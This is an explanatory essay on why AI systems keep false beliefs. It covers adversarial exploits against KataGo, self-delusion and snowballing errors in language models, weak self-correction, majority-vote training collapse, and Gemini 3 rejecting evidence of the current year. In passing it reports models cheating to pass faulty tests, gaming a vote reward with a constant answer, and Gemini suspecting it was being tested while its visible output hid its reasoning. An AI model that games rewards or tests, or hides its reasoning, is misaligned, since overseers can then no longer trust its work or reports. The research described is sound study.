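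The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It loses to amateurs and ranked as a novice on a public Go server. In one typical game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent before the tenth move. The adversary set up a small group that looked lost, then spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring that KataGo had built around it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found.

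Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. According to the Financial Times, he is one level below the top amateur ranking. Without help from a computer during play, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

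### The win estimate as a belief

KataGo's win estimate is a good candidate for a belief. It is an explicit number, so researchers can read it without a probe. KataGo uses it to choose moves, and the rest of the game shows whether it was right. Training also adjusts the estimate to match real results, which gives it the link to truth that Hofweber and colleagues require.

In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. A single loss would be consistent with a 99 per cent estimate, but KataGo lost 97 games in 100, so the estimates were wrong.

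Wang and colleagues also found evidence that the ring itself causes the error. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone so that the ring was no longer closed. The best moves stayed the same and the score changed by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

However, KataGo learns the estimate from games between copies of itself, so the estimate may actually predict who would win if both sides played like KataGo. A copy that rated the ring as safe would be unlikely to attack it, so the ring would usually survive. The estimate could be accurate about those games, much as the frog's signal is accurate if its function is to detect small dark moving things. But KataGo relies on the same estimate against every opponent, and the estimate is badly wrong against one that attacks the ring.

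### Errors that a learner stops testing

In self-play, KataGo uses the same network to choose moves for both sides. If the network gives the side with the ring a 99 per cent chance of winning, it gives the other side 1 per cent. Attacking the ring then looks hopeless, so neither side tries it, and no game result shows that the estimate is wrong. The results KataGo learns from are accurate, but its own play determines which results it gets.

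A much simpler learner can make an error permanent in the same way. Suppose it can play either of two slot machines. It knows that the first pays out half the time. The second pays out 70 per cent of the time, but the learner has never tried it and considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $s$ wins and $f$ losses on the second machine, its estimate of the rate is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

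The estimate for the second machine starts at one half, equal to the first machine's rate, and we assume the learner breaks ties by trying the second machine. If it loses, the estimate falls to one third. The first machine now looks better, so the learner plays that one from then on. It gets no more evidence about the second machine, so its estimate stays at one third.

There is a 30 per cent chance that this happens on the first try. The learner can also win at first and give up later, once its losses outnumber its wins. Counting those cases, the chance that it eventually abandons the better machine is $0.3/0.7$, or about 43 per cent.

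This learner reads each result correctly, unlike a model that mistakes its own past actions for outside information. If it watched somebody else play the second machine, its estimate would approach 70 per cent, as we would expect from Doob's theorem. But when the learner chooses which machine to play, whether it gets more evidence depends on its estimate. If the estimate were too high, the learner would keep playing, see the losses and correct it. In KataGo's case, the neglected machine corresponds to the attack on the ring, which the program rates too low to try.

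### Bonuses for exploring

A common remedy is to give the learner a bonus for trying options it knows little about. In one standard version, the learner plays the machine with the highest score, where the score of a machine is

$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimated rate, $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried that machine, and $t$ is the total number of plays so far. The first machine needs no bonus because the learner already knows its rate. After losing once on the second machine, the learner plays the first machine once. The second machine's score is then $0.33+1.18=1.51$, above the first machine's 0.5, so the learner tries it again. Since $\ln t$ grows without limit, the learner always returns to the second machine eventually, and its estimate of that machine's rate approaches 70 per cent.

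This guarantee depends on trying every option repeatedly. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so a program will never encounter most of them and has to generalise from those it has. KataGo's search includes a bonus for moves it has examined less, but the bonus is smaller for moves the network rates as unpromising. An attack on a ring takes many of these unpromising moves. If it took 20, and the program would play each of them one time in ten, self-play would produce the whole sequence about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A program can therefore explore for a very long time without finding its error.

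Exploration can also fail because of how a learner combines its estimates. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates the future reward from each action in each situation, partly by assuming that the program will take the best-looking action in the next situation. But if the same few adjustable numbers determine all of a program's choices, some combinations of choices are impossible. The program can then choose an action for the sake of a later reward that this very choice puts out of reach. Tyler Lu, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier described this error in 2018 and called it delusional bias. *ConQUR* (2020) repeats their example, in which the best policy available to the program earns 0.5, but Q-learning settles on one that earns 0.3, even though the program sometimes acts at random to explore. The 2018 paper's fix is to record which choices each estimate assumes,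 and to combine estimates only if a single available policy could make all of those choices. Keeping these records takes too much computing for large networks, so ConQUR instead penalises inconsistent estimates and keeps several alternative sets of estimates.

### Three repairs

Researchers can also give KataGo the evidence that its own play leaves out. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three repairs and trained new adversaries against each.

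KataGo's main developer, David Wu, had introduced the first repair in December 2022. He selected positions with rings and started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from them, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo by building a larger, longer ring.

Another adversary beat a December 2023 version of KataGo without using a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones where KataGo would then need to capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and this rule blocked the recapture, which saved an otherwise lost group of the adversary's stones. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so the error wasn't due to missing information about the rule.

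For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, which used a ring with a very small group inside, still won more than half its games at 4,096 positions per move.

The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one to professional strength through self-play, and it had the same weakness.

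| Program | Positions examined per move | Attack | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
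| Transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. One newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games against the version of KataGo produced by the nine rounds when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. But a human can defend against all these rings in much the same way, by capturing the stones inside, while KataGo had to learn new variants separately. Missing evidence therefore explains only part of the error, because even with many examples of rings in its training data, the network didn't learn the general idea that amateurs pick up easily.

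Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they haven't shown this. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that self-play isn't the only cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and tested both on 24 games from the original adversary. The attack's chance of success was 70 per cent against a convolutional network and 24 per cent against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. These networks may share the weakness because rings are also rare in human games.

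The mixed network is the most promising result since the three repairs, but a low success rate on games from an existing adversary is weak evidence of safety. KataGo's first repair stopped the original adversary completely, but a retrained adversary still beat the repaired program. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for its May 2026 release, announces experimental support for training transformers but no fix for rings. An earlier release added an optional memory for analysing games. With it enabled, if a user steps forward through a game until KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, KataGo is more likely to find that move when the user steps back. This can correct an error in one position, but only after someone has led the program to the move.

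Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, though this can reduce a program's win rate. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that a card-game program trained only against its current self won 43.5 per cent of games against the toughest of three test opponents, compared with 40.6 per cent for one trained against earlier versions of itself. The paper suggests that the variety might make a program more robust with longer training.

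### Searching for the next error

Searching for counterexamples by training an adversary works much better than waiting for errors to turn up. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another search method, MADRID, which needs no further training. It looks for a varied set of situations in which a finished program does badly.

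A search for weaknesses can also stop too early. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained didn't use rings. It tricked KataGo, which was playing without looking ahead, into passing when that ended the game in a loss. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's win estimate after its last move was always above 99.5 per cent, but it won only three. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost every game. They found the ring only when they repeated the search against this repaired program.

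The settings of the search also matter. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for programs trained by reinforcement learning, though not on Go. Each defence faced 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5 per cent of attackers, about 22, were largely different for each defence. Someone who tests a new defence with only the attackers that worked best against an old one could easily miss the new defence's weaknesses.

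Looking further ahead during play doesn't always correct the mistake either. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing move after examining a million continuations, and let it examine a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. For some small games, researchers can find any remaining weakness by calculating exactly how much the best possible opponent would gain against a program. Go is far too large for that calculation, so when a search for weaknesses fails, researchers know only that it found none with the method and computing power it used.

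## A model that treats its own output as evidence

KataGo's moves determine which game results it learns from, but it interprets those results correctly. A model that learns by imitating people can make another mistake by treating its own choices as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. It can happen to any system that predicts what a well-informed person would do, acts on the prediction, and then makes further predictions from a history that includes its own action. Language models work this way because they predict each word from text that includes the words they have already output.

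### Two boxes and an expert

A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show what the expert knew.

As long as the model only watches, its inferences are sound. If the expert opens box A, then by Bayes' rule

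$$\Pr(\text{prize in A}\mid\text{A opened})=\frac{\tfrac12\times1}{\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0}=1.$$

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It predicts that the expert would be equally likely to open either box, so it picks at random and gets A. If it treats this choice as an observation, like the expert's choices in the records, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in A, although the true chance is still one half. If it had picked B, it would be just as certain about B.

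The error is in the likelihoods. The expert opens A with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, but the model opens A with probability one half in either case. Its choice is an intervention, an action that doesn't depend on the usual cause. Researchers who study causation write this as $do(\text{A})$, and the calculation becomes

$$\Pr(\text{prize in A}\mid do(\text{A}))=\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\tfrac12.$$

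The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

Finding a frog would at least expose the mistake, but when the evidence is noisier, the mistake can persist however much of it the model sees. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model counts its own choices as evidence, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other, by $0.6/0.1=6$. A loss multiplies them by $0.25/0.75=1/3$. Each losing play therefore still doubles the odds, so a losing streak makes the model more confident that the machine is the best.

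In one run of 20 rounds, the model played the same inferior machine 19 times, although only five rounds paid out. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs where it treated its own choices as evidence. In all three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine. Six runs are very few, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

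### Teaching with an expert present

Ortega and colleagues propose a correction during training that they call counterfactual teaching. In each practice round, the expert sees where the prize is and the model doesn't. The model assigns a probability to each choice the expert might make, then draws its own choice from those probabilities. The expert reveals what it would have chosen, and training moves the model's probabilities towards that answer. But the history the model uses for later predictions contains its own choice and the result. Since the box it picked holds a frog half the time, the model learns that its own choice of a box isn't evidence that the box holds the prize.

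This requires an expert who can respond during training, because records alone aren't enough. Suppose the model opens B where the expert in the record opened A. The record doesn't show what would have happened after opening B. The model can't continue from another record in which the expert opened B, because the prize was in B in that record. More records don't help, since they all come from someone who knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

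Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the error differently. The program doesn't infer hidden causes from its own actions, so only the results of those actions count as evidence.

### An early mistake stays in the text

Writers usually know things they leave out of the text. Someone who writes that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers has probably seen the menu, so the sentence is good evidence about what else the text will contain. A language model may learn this pattern, then produce such a sentence as a guess and treat it as equally good evidence. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps going back to cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it to tacos. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the context reveals what the writer knew.

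Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found a similar pattern in real chatbots. They asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. GPT-4 said no and gave the factors as 13 and 745. Those numbers multiply to 9,685, and in a separate conversation GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

The researchers wrote 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three subjects: prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 and an older model behind ChatGPT nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before showing any working. GPT-4 got 17 per cent right and the older model got 40 per cent. Every question on a given subject had the same correct answer, so a bias towards the wrong word could explain much of the low scores. The researchers then took the false claims from the models' explanations and asked about each one separately. GPT-4 rejected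 87 per cent of its own false claims, and the older model rejected 67 per cent.

The weights therefore often contained enough information to reject the claim, but the context led the model to make it anyway. Self-delusion would explain this, because a person who writes that a number isn't prime has normally found a factor, and the model would be treating its own answer as the same kind of evidence. A simpler explanation is that when people justify an answer in writing, their reasons nearly always support it, so the model may produce supporting reasons without representing them as true. Zhang and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

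When asked to reason step by step before answering, the models correctly answered all the senator questions, at least 90 per cent of the prime number questions and at least 70 per cent of the flight questions. But a mistake in the reasoning could start the same process. In about 95 per cent of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, it made a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

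### Errors that lead to more errors

Later experiments measured how a model's past errors affect its next answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. They then presented the words one at a time and had the model keep a running total of the values. They replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and checked its answer at turn 100. That answer counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically count again.

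The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. As the share of errors in the history rose, their accuracy fell, and larger size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model may drift towards a "personality" that makes errors. This resembles the mistake about the boxes, with the writer's ability as the hidden cause. In human text, a page full of wrong sums usually comes from somebody who is bad at arithmetic, so more wrong sums are likely to follow.

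Qwen3 models that wrote out a chain of thought before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason first, removing earlier turns from the context helped, while instructions to verify their answers helped only partly. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in agents doing simulated household tasks and online shopping, whose earlier actions also stay in their context.

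A running total is a favourable case, because nothing before the previous total is needed to compute the next one. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites Sinha and colleagues' result for reasoning alongside a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models don't recover after going wrong in a conversation.

### Whose mistake it is

A model can also treat an error differently depending on whether it appears in the user's message or in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in both places. In the simplest case, either the user's message asserted that 1 + 1 is 3, or the model's own answer began that way and the model had to continue it. If $P_{\text{user}}$ and $P_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model still reached the right answer, Tsui defines the blind spot as

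$$1-\frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}.$$

On average, 14 open models without training in reasoning recovered from an error in their own answer 64.5 per cent less often than from the same error in the user's message.

In two small models, Tsui found a direction in the activations that depended on whether an error appeared in the user's turn or the model's. When the activations were shifted so that the model's own error looked more like the user's, the model made corrections more often. These models could therefore distinguish their own turn from the user's, as Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires, but they used the distinction backwards, checking the user's text and accepting their own.

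Tsui traces this blind spot to fine-tuning data. In five widely used datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that could introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Putting "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, and fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model datasets reduced it by 76 per cent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

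The 64.5 per cent figure applies to planted errors. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as the user's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent. That is far below the 87 per cent for GPT-4, partly because Zhang and colleagues designed questions whose wrong answers led to easily checked claims. Tsui can't tell whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the mistakes they missed or failed to use it.

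### A second look without new information

Developers often ask a model to review and improve its answer. The review may bring in new information, such as a test result or a search, or it may rely only on the question, the first answer and the model's weights. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier reports of successful self-correction had confused these two kinds of review. In those experiments, the software checked the model's answers against the correct ones and stopped the review as soon as the model got one right.

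Huang and colleagues tested the review with and without this help on school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, software stops at the correct answer | Reviewed twice, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
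| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Some of the differences are small, and GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test. But none of the six scores rose after two reviews without help. GPT-4-Turbo's reviewed answers were less accurate than its first answers with all three wordings of the review request.

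The software's help keeps the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. It also shows the model when an answer is wrong, which is especially useful on a multiple-choice test like CommonSenseQA because it rules out an option.

Simple arithmetic shows why strong models have trouble gaining from a review. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

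$$(1-p)r-pb,$$

which is positive only if $r/b>p/(1-p)$. At 50 per cent accuracy, the model has to fix wrong answers more readily than it spoils right ones. At GPT-4's 95.5 per cent on GSM8K, it has to fix them more than 21 times as readily.

Reviewing an answer can improve it even without new information. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked people and models to answer questions and then reconsider their answers. On multiple-choice mathematics, people's average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 per cent after they reconsidered. Four of the five main models ended up slightly worse or unchanged, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, rose only from 94.8 to 95.3 per cent. When the task was to guess a film reviewer's rating from the review's text, people's errors shrank after they reconsidered, while every model's grew. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern in newer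 models from the GPT-5 series.

They argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, because rereading adds no information about the right answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people had no new information either. A mathematics question already determines its answer, but a second look allows more calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor also becomes more accurate about the digits of $\pi$ through more calculation. The results show that these models made poor use of the extra calculation in their second attempts.

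### Training for self-correction

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to correct their own errors. Before this training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6 per cent of a set of mathematics problems right at first and 41.4 per cent after a request to correct any error. It fixed about 10 per cent of its wrong answers but changed 30 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. The request said there might be an error, which may have encouraged changes.

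Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections didn't solve this. One version still lost 14 points on the second attempt. When Kumar and colleagues added examples where the first answer was right and the model kept it, the model learned to change very little, and the second attempt gained only 0.4 points. Training on a fixed set of first attempts also made the model better at correcting those attempts but worse at correcting the ones it now made itself.

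One experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its own answers, training it in two stages on attempts it generated during training. The first stage rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. Without that constraint, the model could have earned the reward by giving a good first answer and leaving it unchanged. The second stage rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for improvement between them. The trained model scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempt than on its first, whereas the original model had scored 11.2 points lower.

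At test time the model received no hint about which answers were wrong, so it corrected itself without new information. But its ability to do this still depended on outside information that had shaped its weights during training, when software checked every attempt against the correct answer.

### Reasoning models

Developers trained the reasoning models of 2025 in a similar way, by rewarding correct final answers, and the models' chains of thought are full of phrases like "wait, let me check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined whether this checking changes anything. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, found where each solution first reached an answer, and counted everything after that as reflection.

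More than 90 per cent of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17 and 48 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That gain is an improvement on the losses in 2023, but it is small for the amount of computing used. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers when it checked them at the end, and that all five were formatting errors. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

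Kang and colleagues didn't count corrections made before the first answer, which is when most of the useful ones occur. This may be why their result seems to contradict Tsui's finding of hardly any blind spot in reasoning models. *FoE* (2026) sorted models' reactions to errors in their reasoning and found that 67 per cent of the reactions within the first solution were real corrections. In later solutions to the same problem, fewer than 5 per cent were, and most of the rest only looked like corrections. Reasoning models apparently can abandon a faulty step while working but seldom reject a finished answer.

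Training on reflection also seems to improve a model's first answer more than its review of that answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longer solutions raised final accuracy by about 4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

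These results are mostly about mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight leading models by asking them to write valid scientific test questions, criticise them and revise them. Reflection brought modest gains, and the reasoning models had no advantage over the others. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) presents further training that made corrections more effective. However, this training also needs correct answers to select its examples, and very small models gained little from it.

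### Training on the majority answer

For many questions nobody has a correct answer to train on. A common substitute is a vote, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula. If each of $N$ answers is independently correct with probability $p$, and $N$ is odd, the majority is correct with probability

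$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

With five votes and $p=0.6$, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so accuracy rises from 60 to 68 per cent. With $p=0.4$, it falls from 40 to 32 per cent. Voting increases the probability of whichever answer was already more likely. The gains and losses cancel out for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time on half the questions and 40 per cent on the other half.

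The calculation assumes only two possible answers. When there are many, wrong answers often differ from one another, and the right one can win with much less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time, a vote among many responses will almost certainly pick the right one. This helps to explain why voting works well on school mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' tests, nine votes raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent. A debate between copies of the model, using the same number of responses, reached only 83.0 per cent.

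*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the vote as a training signal. Reinforcement learning rewards the responses that match the majority answer, and the updated model generates the responses for the next vote. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right answer 40 per cent of the time, and each round of training moves an answer's probability all the way to its chance of winning a majority vote among five responses. Over four rounds, the wrong answer's probability would rise to 68, 81, 95 and 99.9 per cent, while the right answer's would fall to 0.1 per cent. Real training moves in smaller steps, but *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not it is true.

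This is self-delusion built up over many rounds of training. The software counts the model's own answers as evidence that they are right, just as the slot-machine model counted its own choice as evidence that the machine was good. Ortega and colleagues had warned in 2021 that if a model's text goes back into its training data, training on it will only confirm the model's delusions.

Experiments have found both gains and collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of three Qwen models trained by majority vote peaked early and then fell sharply, particularly on harder questions. An alternative method in the same paper was more stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small Qwen model, after 846 steps of training on science questions, gave the final answer 0 to two unrelated problems. All its responses gave the same answer,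 so it received a perfect reward. On one problem, about how much sugar to dissolve in water, it had already reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams in its reasoning. The model had learned to give an answer that always wins the vote, and nothing in its reasoning suggests that it believed the answer was 0.

Training on a wrong majority answer doesn't always harm a model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes an experiment on 32 problems that were chosen because the majority was almost always wrong. Training on them still improved a model's results on two separate sets of competition mathematics problems. The paper's explanation is that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. That is a better explanation for why the model didn't collapse than for why it improved. The model may have improved because training made it favour its most likely answers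 in general, which helps on any problem where the most likely answer is right. Results from 32 problems may not carry over to large-scale training.

### When checking adds accuracy

A model can improve its own answers if checking them is easier than producing them. Proving that 9,677 is prime requires ruling out 25 possible prime factors, but a single multiplication shows that 13 × 745 is not a correct factorization. Rechecking helps little with an obscure birthday, because confirming the date takes the same fact that the model lacked when it guessed. Long calculations fall between these two cases. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) argues that reflection helps when a model can locate its early mistakes with reasonable probability, and finds that a small Qwen model could sometimes identify the exact step where the researchers had planted an error.

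Checking a claim in a new conversation can help even without new information, because it removes the influence of the model's first answer. GPT-4 rejected false factors it had given earlier when it checked them in a new conversation.

Voting improves accuracy only if the model's errors are at least partly independent. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time, and its five answers are always identical on half of all questions and independent on the rest. Voting doesn't help on the first half, so overall accuracy rises to about 64 per cent, instead of the 68 per cent it would reach if the answers were independent on every question. Different models may be less likely to make the same mistakes, though they can share errors if they learned from the same text.

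An outside test can find a correct answer that a majority vote would miss. Suppose a model writes a correct program 40 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent. By the earlier calculation, a vote among five attempts would lower its accuracy to 32 per cent. If the developer can run each attempt against a test that passes every correct program and no others, the chance that at least one of the five passes is $1-0.6^5$, or 92 per cent. Accuracy is then limited by the quality of the test. In Jose and Stastny's experiment the tests were wrong, and the model learned to pass them by cheating.

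## A chatbot that would not accept the current year

Outside evidence can correct a model only if the model accepts it. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who cofounded OpenAI, tried to convince Google's chatbot Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he had early access to the model, which Google released on 18 November. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, reprints his account.

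The model replied that Karpathy must be tricking it. He showed it articles, images and Wikipedia entries, but it said he had made them with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" that they were fake, including tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right.

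Karpathy told this as a funny story about one conversation, and he suspected that Google had given him an early version with a stale system prompt (the instructions that a developer places at the start of every conversation). But the released model made the same mistake even when its system prompt gave the correct date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking it to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, which the model took to be in the future. In its chain of thought, the model treated the newsletter as fiction, but the edits it returned did not show this.

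### How a true belief expires

Gemini 3's knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Even if its training data was accurate on that date, it could have left the model with false beliefs by November. Blair found, for example, that the model did not believe GPT-5 was a real model. That belief was correct until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

The gap starts with the delay before release, which was nearly ten months for Gemini 3 and can be longer. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page lists the same cutoff for that model and a release date of 19 May 2026, almost 16 months later. People then use a model for months or years while its weights stay the same.

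Models also tend to place the present too early. In *Time craziness from the past*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 gave the date as May 2024 on 29 March 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a month long after it ends. When developers stop collecting text, little has been written about the last few months, so the data seems to end earlier than it does.

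A model with no clock can still make a sensible estimate of the date. Suppose its data ends on 31 January 2025, it is equally likely to be released at any time from 6 to 16 months later, and any given conversation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the year after release. The average date is then 17 months after the cutoff, at the end of June 2026. The probabilities are about 10 per cent for 2025, 79 per cent for 2026 and 10 per cent for 2027. The probability of 2024 is zero, even if the model wrongly estimated its cutoff as the end of July 2024.

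The ranges are invented, and developers also run models before release, so a model should assign some probability to the earlier months of 2025. But under any reasonable ranges, it should not be nearly certain that it is still 2024, and it should treat a user's mention of November 2025 as plausible.

### When more evidence changes nothing

Now suppose that a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of 2024 over 2025, and that each article the user shows it is 20 times as probable if the year is 2025. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ independent articles the odds in favour of 2024 are

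$$\frac{999}{20^n}.$$

Three good articles are enough to overturn the model's belief that the year is 2024, which started at 99.9 per cent. The first brings the odds down to about 50 to 1, which is still a probability of 98 per cent. The second lowers the probability to 71 per cent and the third to 11 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the articles are independent, and they aren't if one hoaxer could have made them all. Say the model thinks that, if it is still 2024, there is a 5 per cent chance that the user is staging an elaborate hoax, and that such a user could produce any number of convincing articles. The first article still has a likelihood ratio of $1/0.05=20$, and belief in 2024 falls to 98 per cent. After that, the only version of 2024 left standing is the one with the hoax in it, and it predicts the next article just as well as 2025 does. Every later ratio is 1. The odds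 stay at

$$999\times0.05=49.95$$

after two articles or two thousand.

If the model starts by assuming that anything it sees could be staged, even the first article has a likelihood ratio of 1, and its belief in 2024 stays at 99.9 per cent. The model applies Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, and the error comes mostly from its starting odds. If it began with even odds between the two years and the same 5 per cent suspicion of a hoax, one article would lower its belief in 2024 to about 5 per cent.

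Gemini went further than this in its replies to Karpathy and found signs of forgery in real thumbnails. Thinking a hoax was possible would not by itself give a learner reason to see such signs, so the model was probably misreading the evidence as well as discounting it.

The same arithmetic may explain why the search tool worked. Forging search results is much harder than forging an article. If the model thought that only one hoaxer in a thousand could do it, a search result would have a ratio of 1,000, and the model's belief in 2024 would drop from 98 to about 5 per cent. The model may instead have learned to go along with whatever its search tool returns, and one conversation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

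### Search results that look like satire

Even with search, the model did not always accept the current year. In February 2026, the blogger jefftk (2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*) asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the Department of War. It correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its chain of thought it had called the news items it found "alternate reality or satire", partly because they had dates in 2026. When he asked about a radio-style show that the vice president had hosted from the White House, the model concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing it. It treated the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence.

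A user might forge a few articles, but a tester could also control the search results and the clock. Once the model assigns a high enough probability to being tested this way, none of its tools can give it strong evidence of the current year, because the results would be about as likely if a tester had faked them.

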